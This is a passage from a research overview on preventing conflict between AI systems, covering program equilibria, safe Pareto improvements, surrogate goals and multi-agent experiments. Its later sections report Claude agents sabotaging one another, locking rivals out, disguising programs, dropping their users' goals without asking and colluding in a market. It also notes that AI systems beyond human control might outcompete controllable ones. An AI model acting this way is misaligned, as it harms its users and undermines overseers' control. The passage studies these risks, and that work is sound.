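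## Whether more capable AI systems would solve the problem themselves

Research on conflict between AI systems would be wasted if the systems were certain to avoid conflict without it. Allan Dafoe, director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind and a founder of the Cooperative AI Foundation, calls the idea that they would avoid it the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", and has discussed it in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) gives his definition, which is that sufficiently advanced AI will be "extremely capable at cooperating with other advanced AIs".

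Their own framework depends on the slightly different question of whether a system capable enough to start a conflict that hurts it will also be capable enough to avoid one. Dafoe's hypothesis concerns very advanced systems, while this question also covers the first dangerous ones. Even if the most advanced systems would cooperate very well, earlier ones might fight a war before those systems exist.

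### Why very capable systems might get along

In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) made one of the earliest arguments for the hypothesis, comparing AI systems to two companies that want to cooperate. The companies can trade, but then they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. They can also merge, which avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep managers and employees acting in the owners' interests. Two AI systems could merge by creating a third that serves both their goals, and Dai thought this might suit them much better than it suits companies.

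In the arms race between two governments described earlier, a merged system that gave both governments' payoffs equal weight would get a total of −2 if both sides held back, −3 if only one built up and −4 if both did. It would hold back on both sides, since that gives the highest total and no rival could build up against it.

AI systems could also cooperate without merging. Suppose the two governments' systems can read each other's programs before they decide about weapons. A's program holds back if B's program is identical to it, and builds up otherwise. If B uses the same program, both get −1. If B switches to any other program, A builds up and B gets −2 at best. Neither side gains by switching, so holding back is an equilibrium even in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The systems could bind themselves to the result of a simulated war by building a successor whose only goal is to carry out the treaty.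 Clifton calls this a "value handshake".

Simple versions of such tools exist. Sun, Crapis and colleagues write in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that cryptographic devices already help algorithmic agents coordinate when opponents could profit by cheating them. But they think it is unclear whether the techniques researchers study would still work under real incentives and attacks.

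Even if the hypothesis is true, people may not benefit. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that robots would use laws to keep the peace among themselves, and that the same laws would protect human property. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replies that AI systems that can merge don't need such laws. Dai also points out that a system that lets people shut it down may be unable to merge with one that doesn't. If merging is a big advantage, systems that people can control could lose out to those they can't.

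### The first systems able to fight

Merging is easiest to imagine if each system's goals are written down in a formula that others can read. Leskelä notes in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that early discussions of AI safety often assumed such designs. Today's systems acquire their abilities through training, and the result is hard to interpret. A rival could have a complete copy of such a system and still not know what it would do in a crisis. Leskelä compares this to the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons biologists have mapped but still mostly don't understand.

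Checking whether two programs are identical doesn't require understanding them, but it only helps copies of the same system cooperate. Systems from rival companies would fail the check even if both were willing to cooperate. Leskelä thinks people could be more credible to each other than separately trained AI systems are, because all humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them to living in groups.

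A capable enough system might redesign itself so that others could examine its inner workings. But Clifton suggests that AI systems may be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can redesign themselves or examine a rival's inner workings. In the meantime, they might be little better than people at proving what they know and making promises that others can trust. If this period lasted three years, with a 2% chance of catastrophic conflict each year, the total risk would be about 6%, however well later systems avoided conflict.

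Competition may also discourage a system from making itself easier to trust, since a redesign takes time. Suppose A and B are again competing for a prize worth 100. A expects 60 from a deal and 40 from a war, and thinks there is a 10% risk of war, so its expected payoff is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58. A redesign would remove the risk, but B might get ahead in the meantime and reduce A's share of the deal to 55. In that case A does better by staying opaque. It will redesign itself only if the delay would reduce its share by less than 2.

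If a war were worth −100 to A, staying opaque would be worth only 44, so A would accept the delay. As in Chicken, higher stakes make A more careful only if A recognises them and would itself suffer the damage.

Some facts may be hard to prove however capable the AI systems are. Clifton imagines civilisations so complex that the only way to learn how willing one is to fight is to simulate it, which takes a lot of resources. Even then, the other side would have to check that it was simulating the actual civilisation. Leskelä adds that a system could secretly change something in the outside world before making itself readable, and an inspector who looked only at the system would miss the change.

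Systems that can't interpret one another's workings might share the cost of a far more powerful arbitrator to check their promises. Leskelä considers this possible but expensive, because the arbitrator would have to become more powerful as the systems it checks improved, and it might cost more than the extra deals were worth. A cheaper method relies on existing trust. If A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have worked together for years, A and C can make agreements through B. A good record isn't enough by itself, since a system might keep every promise until a dispute arises that is large enough to let it eliminate its rivals.

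Leskelä does give one reason for optimism: promises to cooperate may be easier to make credible than threats. If inspecting a commitment takes work from both sides, a party that expects to gain from a promise will do its share, while the target of a threat can refuse to look. This argument doesn't cover simple machines, such as one that automatically retaliates when its sensors detect an attack. They are easy to understand and work well for destructive threats, but usually can't express a complicated trade agreement.

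### Binding a successor too early

Even systems that can make perfectly credible commitments may make incompatible ones. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that want the same resource. Each can build a successor that must demand 60% of it, and each needs some time to verify what the other has done. If A acts first and B learns of it in time, B can settle for 40%. If both act before either finds out, their successors together demand 120%. Even if the successors are much more intelligent than the AIs that built them and understand exactly what went wrong, they can't lower their demands.

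This is a commitment race, and making the demands conditional may not fix it. Each successor could demand 60% unless it verified that the other had made an incompatible commitment. But if B knows that A would then back down, B can commit to demanding 80%. A may foresee this and keep its unconditional demand, and B may reason the same way.

The online post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could resist pressure from a rival by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. In April 2025 the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, but still thinks the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster. That would help in the 60% example if the overlap of 20 counts as small.

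### What intelligence may not settle

Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), doubts that bargaining skill would be enough to prevent conflict, even without a race. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the American and Soviet governments came close to nuclear war although both regarded it as a catastrophe. Torges argues that making Kennedy and Khrushchev superintelligent would not have guaranteed peace.

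Two superintelligent leaders might have different priors, the beliefs an agent starts with before it sees any evidence. Suppose A demands 30 from B and threatens an attack that would make B lose 100. If B thinks there is only a 20% chance that A means it, B expects to lose 20 by refusing, which is less than 30, so B refuses. If A does mean it, A attacks. Fearon's argument that rational agents with the same information should agree about their chances works only if they also have the same priors. Torges thinks AI systems could end up with different priors because of random differences at the start of training, or because they trained against different opponents. More experience might not remove the difference, because the same behaviour can fit several theories about what an opponent would do in a crisis.

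The leaders might also disagree about what is fair. In the dispute over 100, one rule gave A 50 and another gave A 60. Both sides could agree to choose one of these rules, but any method of choosing would favour somebody, a problem Torges calls "incompatibility problems all the way down".

However, the problem may shrink at each step. If A and B choose between the two rules by tossing a coin, A gets 55 on average. If they instead use a lottery that gives A's preferred rule a 60% chance, A gets 56. Their disagreement has shrunk from 10 units to 1. Two flexible agents might well settle at that point, but agents that had already committed to a rule wouldn't enter the lottery.

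Torges accepts that many advanced systems might be reasonable enough to work out an acceptable rule together, but sees no guarantee that training will favour this kind of reasoning. As evidence, Torges cites research on people playing the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers usually ranged from 42% to 48% among Western university students, and from 25% to 57% across 15 small-scale societies. Most studies have also found less cooperation in games between people from different cultures than in games within one culture. Torges considers these studies only weak evidence about incompatible ideas of fairness, because the players may simply have distrusted strangers.

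### Keeping a safeguard available

CLR's agenda deals with safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), the changes to bargaining mentioned earlier that leave nobody worse off. CLR concedes that advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs by default. But it doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely, and it thinks the conflicts SPIs could prevent are serious enough to justify improving the odds. Suppose AI systems would use SPIs in 95% of the disputes where they matter. Research that raised this to 97% would prevent two-fifths of the failures.

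People or early AI systems might unintentionally make SPIs impossible. For example, a developer might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval, a seemingly sensible precaution against misalignment. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal meant to draw threats away from what its overseer values. CLR suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any human, and thinks this would add very little risk. Someone would still have to ensure that the AI couldn't pass off a different change as a surrogate goal.

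A party could also remove its rivals' reasons to accept an SPI. If A demands more because it expects the SPI to make any conflict less harmful, B may do better to refuse the SPI. CLR says researchers don't yet fully understand when each side would want to take part, so developers could make this mistake without noticing.

More capable AI might eventually answer these questions too, and CLR is preparing to hand some of them over to AI assistants. So far, CLR has found models mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material. This informal judgement could soon be out of date, but it suggests that skill at other tasks doesn't automatically bring skill at unfamiliar kinds of bargaining.

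### Why developers might do better than their successors

Torges thinks today's developers may find it easier to agree than more far-sighted AI systems would, because the developers know less. Suppose two companies must choose a common standard for how their systems bargain. One standard would eventually give the first company 60 and the second 40, and another would do the reverse. If the companies know this, each insists on the standard that favours it. If neither knows which standard will favour it, each expects 50 from either one, which is better than the 30 it would get from a war.

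People also tend to fear losses more than they value equal gains, and their concern doesn't grow in proportion when numbers get very large. Torges expects this to make human negotiators care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about winning the largest possible share of the future. AI systems are less likely to have these biases.

This advantage may not last, because a company that becomes confident of leading the race will start to prefer standards that reward the leader. Ignorance also makes it harder to judge whether a standard will work. In Torges's simple model, agreement is nearly certain only when one developer is clearly ahead and the other adapts to its choice. In a close race, each developer may fix its design before seeing the other's, and if they release a series of systems, each may hold out for the standard it prefers.

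Developers who want an agreement can make their separate systems compatible or build one system together.

| | Separate but compatible systems | One joint system |
|---|---|---|
| What developers agree on | Training conditions, negotiation procedures or instructions for human trainers | A shared project or a full merger |
| Bargaining between their systems | Continues, with less risk of incompatible demands | Ends |
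| Keeping the agreement | Cheap if neither side gains by breaking it | Expensive to manage, but harder to abandon |
| Main difficulty | Specifying compatibility for systems that nobody fully understands | Deciding how the system should balance the developers' wishes |

Torges tentatively prefers a joint system, especially in a close race, because it also removes the pressure to race. But it would need a shared administration, and Torges knows of no case in which organisations merged simply to solve a coordination problem. The partners in the particle physics laboratory CERN and the International Space Station mainly wanted to share costs and expertise. Torges therefore tentatively expects compatible systems instead, except perhaps where a few private developers take the stakes very seriously.

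Agreements on compatible systems may be harder to keep than they are in Torges's model, where a developer that departs from the agreed standard hurts itself as well as its rival. In a game like Chicken, however, a developer could gain by secretly making its system less likely to give way, so someone would have to check for this. Torges suggests that companies train or test their systems against one another before release. The first system released could then set the terms for later ones, but that would give every company another reason to hurry.

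### When it would be safe to wait

Leaving the problem to future AI systems would be safe if they could prove facts about themselves and make binding promises before anyone gave them the power to start a disastrous conflict. People have some control over which comes first. A government could refuse to let an AI system handle military threats until the system could show a rival how it reasons. But the government would have to believe that it could delay safely, and its rival might not wait.

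Waiting also requires that nobody commit an AI system to a demand, or to a design that can't change, in the meantime. This seems harder to ensure, because it depends on the least careful parties. If one party commits its system too early, it may only take an unfair share, but if two do, the result can be war. The systems would also need similar enough priors and ideas of fairness, or enough flexibility to compromise. Learning from similar data may make their priors and ideas of fairness similar enough, but Torges notes that even the same training procedure can produce incompatible bargaining rules by chance.

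If these conditions hold, researchers can leave most of the detailed theory to AI assistants, but not the design choices that have to be made before the assistants are good enough. One precaution would be to keep AI systems from making irreversible bargaining commitments for now, which would be only a small disadvantage to super-cooperative successors. But CLR warns that such measures could also delay useful commitments. Surrogate goals, for instance, may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment.

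## Proposed techniques for preventing costly conflict

Researchers have already designed some tools that future AI systems might use to avoid conflict. Most exist only as mathematics or proposals, and a few as prototypes.

### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studies games in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program can read the other's code, so a player can make its action depend on how the other player's program is written.

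The program described earlier, which holds back in the arms race only if the rival's program is identical to it, follows Tennenholtz's proposal for the Prisoner's Dilemma. A government takes no risk by submitting this program, because the program never holds back against a rival that builds up. Tennenholtz calls the result a program equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by submitting a different program.

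He also proved a much more general theorem. Programs can make any outcome an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least as much as it would if the others did their best to minimize its payoff. Each program contains the agreed outcome and a punishment for any player whose program differs. In Chicken, with the payoffs given earlier, a driver can always get at least −1 by swerving, so the theorem covers the outcome in which both drivers swerve and the two in which only one does.

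With so many equilibria, the players again have to choose one. Suppose A submits a program under which B must swerve, and B submits one under which A must swerve. The texts differ, so each program holds firm as punishment, and the drivers crash. The theorem shows that programs can enforce a peaceful deal, but the players still have to pick the same one.

Players who want the same deal can still fail to reach it if their programs compare texts. One extra space in B's program makes the texts differ, and two governments that both meant to hold back would build up. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, calls Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and studies programs that run the other program to find out what it does. These programs treat opponents that act the same way alike, even if their code differs.

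Programs that run each other may never finish, because A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise copies what the other program does against it. If the probability is 5% and both governments use the program, the chain stops after 20 steps on average. It always stops at a program that cooperates, and every earlier step copies that choice, so both governments hold back. A government that always built up would get −1.9 on average instead of −1.

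These results are theorems about programs that players can read or run exactly. For today's AI systems, running a copy seems more promising than reading the program, because their inner workings are hard to interpret. But a system might behave differently if it suspected that it was a simulated copy.

### Keeping the demands and removing the war

Suppose A and B are again competing for a prize worth 100, and each demands 60. Their demands total more than the prize, so they fight, and war is worth 40 to A and 20 to B. Before bargaining, they could instead agree to settle any clash by running the trusted simulation described earlier and giving the prize to the simulated winner. With the same demands, A would then get 60 on average and B would get 40. If one of them backs down, they reach the same deal as they would have without the agreement.

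This is a safe Pareto improvement, and it can succeed where a simple compromise fails. Suppose each side thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will back down and accept 40. A then expects 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56 from bargaining and B expects 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52, so both reject an even split. Both can accept the simulation without agreeing about who would have backed down, because it raises A's expected payoff to 60 and B's to 56.

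Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) first formalized the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In their main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each has a commission of experts decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. A country with an army can invade one without, so by default both raise armies. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

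| Choices | Real payoffs with armies | Real payoffs without armies | Payoffs the commissions must use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The countries can tell their commissions to raise no army but to treat clashing demands as if they meant war. The commissions then face the same payoffs as before, so they should bargain as before. In one equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, and the demands clash in one case out of 16. Each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1 because a clash no longer does damage. The countries gain even if they don't know how often the demands would clash.

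Each country's instruction must apply only if the other country gives its own commission the same instruction. Otherwise Bobbesia could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

The proof assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption could fail if a commission that knows there is no army becomes bolder, so the commission has to care about the artificial payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that each country could pay its commission according to those payoffs. They also show that finding such improvements is NP-complete, so no known method finds them quickly in every large game.

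A valid SPI improves on the default instructions but may not be a country's best choice. Aliceland might do better by publicly ordering its commission to invade whatever happens. Oesterheld raised this objection himself. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) discusses it and thinks the answer may be an SPI that improves on every strategy an agent could start with, including such orders.

Other work looks for SPIs that are easier to find or enforce. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) uses promises that others can check after the game from what happened. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) lets the players pay each other or an outsider. In one of its games, two drivers get 3 each if both swerve and −9 each if they crash. They first bargain with tokens that stand for the real moves. If both choose the "dare" token, both drivers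 swerve in the real game, but each must pay 12 to an outsider. This leaves each with −9, the same as in a crash, so bargaining with tokens is as risky as playing the original game.

The drivers benefit because they sell the right to that payment in advance. If an outsider thinks each driver will dare one time in six, a payment of 24 has a 1 in 36 chance of coming due, so the outsider would pay up to about 0.67 for the right to it. The drivers can share that sum whatever happens later. This works only if they can pay with something that matters to them as much as the crash would.

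Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine options per player. Payments between the players made SPIs considerably more common and more valuable, but also tended to make it harder to agree on one, because the players then had money to divide as well. The experiment compares the methods with one another, but random games may not resemble real disputes, so it doesn't show how often any of the methods would prevent a war.

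### Surrogate goals

SPIs grew out of the idea of a surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post. That post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, describes the extra goal as a "honeypot" for threats.

Suppose an AI agent working for criminals threatens to delete a hospital's patient records unless the hospital pays. The hospital has prepared by giving its own AI system an extra goal, to protect a file of random digits. The system responds to a threat against the file exactly as it would to a threat against the records. If deleting the file is slightly less risky for the criminals, perhaps because the police would care less, they will threaten the file instead. If the hospital's system gives in to 70% of threats,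 the criminals get paid as often as before, but when the system refuses and they carry out the threat, the hospital loses only random digits.

The system has to respond almost identically to threats against the file and threats against the records. If it gives in less often to threats against the file, the criminals will go back to threatening the records. If it gives in much more often, the hospital becomes a more profitable target. CLR points out that the system doesn't have to actually care about the file, as long as others can be sure that it will respond as if it did.

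*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) argues that uncertainty makes this balance harder to strike. In its model, threateners privately know how much they would lose by carrying out each threat, for example through damage to their reputation. Suppose any criminal would lose 4 by deleting the file, and most would lose 5 by deleting the records. One group expects no investigation, so it would lose only 3 by deleting the records, and it still threatens them. The hospital could attract this group to the file by giving in more readily to threats against the file, but that would also reward every other group.

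Surrogate goals are still mostly a proposal. Researchers have built early prototypes with language models, but making a model respond to two kinds of threat in the same way is much easier than convincing an unfamiliar adversary that it will.

### Why an agent might refuse an improvement

An SPI helps everyone if they all adopt it and their demands stay the same, but an agent may doubt that both conditions will hold. CLR describes three reasons an agent might refuse an SPI.

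The other side may bargain harder because simulating the conflict makes it less damaging. In the dispute over 100, A can expect 40 from a real war but 60 from a simulated one. If A is free to change its demand, it has no reason to accept less than 60, although it might have accepted 40 to avoid a real war. B can protect itself by agreeing to the simulation only if doing so leaves A's demand unchanged.

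That doesn't protect B from agents that refuse to use SPIs at all. They might take B's willingness to join as a sign of weakness and demand more from it.

The two sides may also want different SPIs. A might propose the simulation, which gives A 60 and B 40 on average, while B proposes a coin toss for the whole prize. Either proposal is better for both sides than war, but if each side insists on its own, they fight anyway.

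### A fallback that does not reward stubbornness

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, identified conditions under which agents would want to take part in a safe Pareto improvement. In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their overseers. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. Each assistant insists on its overseer's favourite slot, so they don't agree, no meeting takes place, and both people get 0.

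DiGiovanni and his co-authors add a second step. Each assistant submits a program that first bargains as it would without this step. If the result is wasteful and both programs allow renegotiation, each program lists the better outcomes it would accept. The programs then choose an outcome on both lists, or keep the original result if there is none.

The first assistant still hopes to get slot 1, but it can safely add slot 3 to its list. Slot 3 is worth only 1 to the second person, the same as slot 1, so the second assistant gains nothing by rejecting slot 1 to get slot 3. By the same reasoning, the second assistant can safely list slot 3 too, and the meeting takes place. A coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would be more generous, worth 2 to each person on average, but it would give the second assistant a reason to reject slot 1 to get the toss.

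Under the general theorem's assumptions, agents will be willing to use programs that guarantee each of them a minimum payoff. This minimum is the worst payoff the agent could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no agent could do better without another doing worse. Roughly, no agent ends up worse off than if it had given in completely.

How much the guarantee helps depends on how bad the conflict would be. In Chicken, a crash is worth −10 and giving in is worth −1, so the guarantee prevents most of the loss. In the dispute over 100, giving in completely leaves an agent with 0, while war is worth 40 to A and 20 to B, so the guarantee adds nothing. It protects agents from conflicts worse than surrender, which are the catastrophes CLR worries about most, but it may not help with ordinary wasteful fights. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that agents sometimes have no incentive to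 go beyond the guaranteed minimum.

The theorem assumes that:

- the agents can read one another's programs exactly and know what every outcome is worth to everyone;
- they submit their programs at the same time;
- an agent that expects to do equally well with two programs chooses the one more open to renegotiation;
- each agent is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate or for listing the fallback.

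The assumption about punishment seems the easiest to dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues think it implausible that an agent would treat a counterpart worse for making an offer that leaves it no worse off. CLR's agenda describes the objection that an agent afraid of manipulation might ignore everything about other programs except whether they use SPIs, and bargain harder against all that do. The agenda also reports that the published procedure offers the fallback too freely, so a counterpart has little to lose by bargaining aggressively. CLR thinks a conditional offer would fix this but hasn't confirmed it. Its unpublished work suggests that the agents may not have to commit at the same time.

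### Two tests for unchanged demands

Agents may join an SPI only if joining doesn't lead others to demand more, so they need a way to judge what the others would have demanded otherwise. CLR considers two tests. An agent passes the first, participation independence, if it makes the same demands it would have made if its counterpart hadn't joined. It passes the second, foreknowledge independence, if it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that its counterpart wouldn't join.

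Suppose A expects most rivals to accept the simulation, so it demands 60 whether or not B joins. A's demand is participation-independent, and B loses nothing by joining. But the demand is not foreknowledge-independent, because A would have demanded only 50 if it had known from the start that B would refuse. If B refuses and demands 50, the two demands total 110 and they fight a real war. Without the prospect of an SPI, A would have demanded 50 and they would have shared the prize.

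CLR hasn't settled whether agents need to pass the stricter test of foreknowledge independence. If they do, the timing of an agent's adoption of a surrogate goal matters more. An agent that already has the goal when it sets its demands has something to lose from the threats those demands provoke. An agent that adopts the goal afterwards may have set its demands too high because it expected any threats to be harmless.

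### CLR's plans for SPIs

CLR's current agenda has three parts, which are mostly plans so far. In the first, CLR will test whether current models give bad advice about commitments. A model might recommend an irreversible demand without considering alternatives, misunderstand what an SPI is, or treat a disputed theory as settled. The tests will begin as conversations and progress to simulated negotiations in which agents delegate to other agents. CLR also wants to test whether simple remedies help, such as giving a model material about SPIs to read. It expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases and isn't sure that the results will apply to future systems.

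The conceptual part will examine the theorem's assumptions and look for ways developers might accidentally make SPIs impossible. CLR hopes to turn the findings into a checklist of warning signs and a short case aimed at technical staff at AI companies. The case would include historical precedents such as single combat, in which two champions fought in place of their armies.

CLR also wants to be ready to use AI research assistants. It is developing a benchmark with tasks such as repairing a faulty proof or noticing where a document confuses two meanings of "what you would have done without SPIs". It plans to keep the benchmark private for now, because companies could train on it and improve their models' general reasoning. CLR is less worried that a misaligned assistant would sabotage the research, since SPIs are meant to benefit every party, including misaligned AI systems.

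### Training that does not reward spite

SPIs assume that agents would rather avoid the damage of a fight, which may not be true of spiteful agents. Macé and colleagues add that spite could keep aligned systems from forming alliances against misaligned ones.

Developers can stop rewarding agents for beating their opponents, as described earlier, and still rank them, as long as they compare each agent mostly with agents it never meets. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 agents and keeps the better half. If the agents play in fixed pairs and the developer keeps the winner of each pair, every agent gains by hurting its partner. If the developer instead ranks all 1,000 by their own scores, hurting a partner raises an agent's rank by at most one place, so giving up even a few points to do it would usually be a mistake.

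Macé and colleagues also suggest filtering out human feedback that could favour spite. For example, raters might prefer a negotiating assistant that humiliates the other side to one that gets the same price politely. A developer could remove such comparisons before training the reward model, but would need to keep those in which the assistant was merely firm, or the resulting assistant might give in too easily.

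These are proposals, and Macé and colleagues say that researchers need to solve several problems before they have good interventions.

### Identity, reputation and enforceable promises

People who can't read one another's minds still make deals, partly because courts, banks and public records deter cheating. AI agents could use similar institutions without anyone needing to understand how the agents work inside. This fits Hammond and colleagues' call for secure ways for agents to interact.

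A shared system for agents would need a way to identify them. Suppose an agent can gain 10 by cheating a customer, while a good reputation is worth 2 in each of its next 20 deals. It would lose 40 by cheating, so it stays honest. But if it can get a new name for 1 and start again with the same prospects, cheating leaves it 9 better off. The system could prevent this by tying every name to a person or company that remains responsible for it. It would also have to record changes to the agent, because a good record is weak evidence about a model that its owner replaced yesterday.

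Reputation is less useful when a single dispute matters more than all future business, and an enforceable deposit could work better. In the arms race, any penalty above 1 for building up was enough to make both governments hold back. Each could deposit 2 in a smart contract that returns the money only if inspectors confirm that the depositor has held back. The contract can enforce the penalty automatically but can't verify compliance itself, so both governments must still trust the inspectors.

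DiGiovanni and colleagues mention smart contracts that carry out a transaction only if other contracts contain certain terms, and climate laws that would bind a country only if other countries passed suitable laws. Smart contracts already work as prototypes for simple commitments about digital assets. A common identity and reputation system for AI agents from many companies is still a proposal, and using any of these techniques to prevent a war is even more speculative.

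A system that enforces promises could also enforce threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that when agents can verify one another's decision procedures, aggressive commitments may become more credible and therefore more attractive. Human law offers a partial answer because, as Clifton observes, it typically doesn't let people arrange to be locked up if they fail to carry out a threat. A commitment service for AI agents could likewise enforce promises to pay or disarm but refuse to enforce threats. It would be harder to classify an agent's promise to walk away from any deal below a certain value, which could be an honest statement of the agent's limits or the opening move in a commitment race.

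## What experiments with language-model agents have found

Program games and safe Pareto improvements assume agents that work out their payoffs and act on them. Today's AI agents may behave differently, and experiments can show how. Earlier multi-agent research mostly used board games and other narrow tasks, often with small programs that had learned only one game. A language-model agent can read unfamiliar rules, bargain in ordinary language and run commands on a computer, so researchers can test commercial models together on a shared task. They can also rerun the task, changing one thing at a time, which METR couldn't do after the attack on Hugging Face.

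### A shared lake and a disarmed Europe

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately decides how much to catch, and then all five see the catches and discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish never recover.

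If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and grow back to 100, so the group can repeat this indefinitely. If each takes 12, the 40 that remain grow to only 80. Taking another 60 tons in the second month leaves 20, which grow to 40, so in the third month there isn't enough for everyone to take 12. Two other versions use grazing land and a polluted river but have the same arithmetic.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five times in each version, and all five agents in a run were copies of one model. A run succeeded if the resource lasted 12 months. Only these models ever succeeded:

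| Model | Successful runs out of 15 | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 3.9 |

Agents running on several of the other models used up the whole resource in the first month and got 20 units each. A careful group would have collected 120 each over the year. Agents that could communicate overused the resource 21% less than agents that could not.

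*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) modifies the board game Diplomacy to reward peace. In the usual game, seven European powers fight over provinces called supply centres until one power holds 18, so any cooperation is temporary. In the new version, a player earns a point each year for every supply centre it holds beyond the number of military units it keeps. A player with five centres earns 4 points if it keeps one unit and none if it keeps five. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to collect as many points as it can rather than beat the others.

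When copies of one model played all seven powers, most models earned a lot of points by disarming together and took far fewer supply centres from one another than in the usual game. Disarming early leaves everyone open to attack, but Mukobi and colleagues proved that, on a simplified board, it can be an equilibrium if the other players would join forces to punish anyone who rearmed. The language models were less prepared to deal with rearmament, and agents designed to exploit them could do so easily.

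Cooperation in GovSim was also fragile. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents interact for three simulated months, then added a fifth instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. Successful runs fell from 8 out of 15 to 5, and the agents' shares became much less equal. In one successful run, the original four persuaded the newcomer to take less.

These scores are from models that are now several generations old, but researchers still use the simulation. For example, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses it to study whether agents can change their own rules as a shared resource collapses. Researchers have also tested newer models on tasks that look more like real work.

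### Three agents with incompatible instructions

One of these tests, in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), was based on something the company had seen in real use. Anthropic had three copies of a Claude model translate the same program, each into a different programming language. Each copy had its own computer, and all three could change the program on a shared fourth computer. At first none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model and watched each group for four hours. Claude comes in several lines, including Sonnet, Opus and the more capable Mythos, and a higher number means a newer version.

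With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They stopped each other's programs, disguised their own, and locked rivals out of the shared computer. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent in control by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. Agents that made peace often cleaned up the damage, explained that their instructions conflicted, and asked for a person to step in.

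This is a small example of unendorsed conflict. The three instructions conflicted, but it is hard to imagine that anyone who gave them would have approved of the sabotage, and a short message to a person could have prevented it. The safeguard of consulting the overseer failed because the agents asked only after they had fought.

The 98% figure also overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some of its runs one agent locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic notes that models that are better at carrying out plans can also take forceful action faster. A lockout is easy to undo, but an attack on a power station might not be, and a model's skill at making peace afterwards would then help much less.

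In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see whose version of the program performed best. The program could end up in only one programming language, so they couldn't divide the prize, and the contest served the same purpose as the lottery that Fearon and Powell describe. It worked because the losers accepted the result. But in one run, the agent assigned Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral and still favour Rust. This is an example of Torges's problem of agreeing on a fair rule when every rule favours somebody.

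The losing agents also gave up what their users had asked for, under a procedure the agents had invented. The users might well prefer that to four hours of sabotage, but nobody asked them. Keeping peace with other agents can conflict with loyalty to overseers, even in a dispute about programming languages.

### Agents that stop competing

Anthropic found collusion between agents as easily as it found conflict. It had three to eight agents buy the same product at the same wholesale price and resell it, each trying to maximise its own profit. In this kind of market, which economists call Bertrand competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers should keep undercutting one another until the price is barely above cost.

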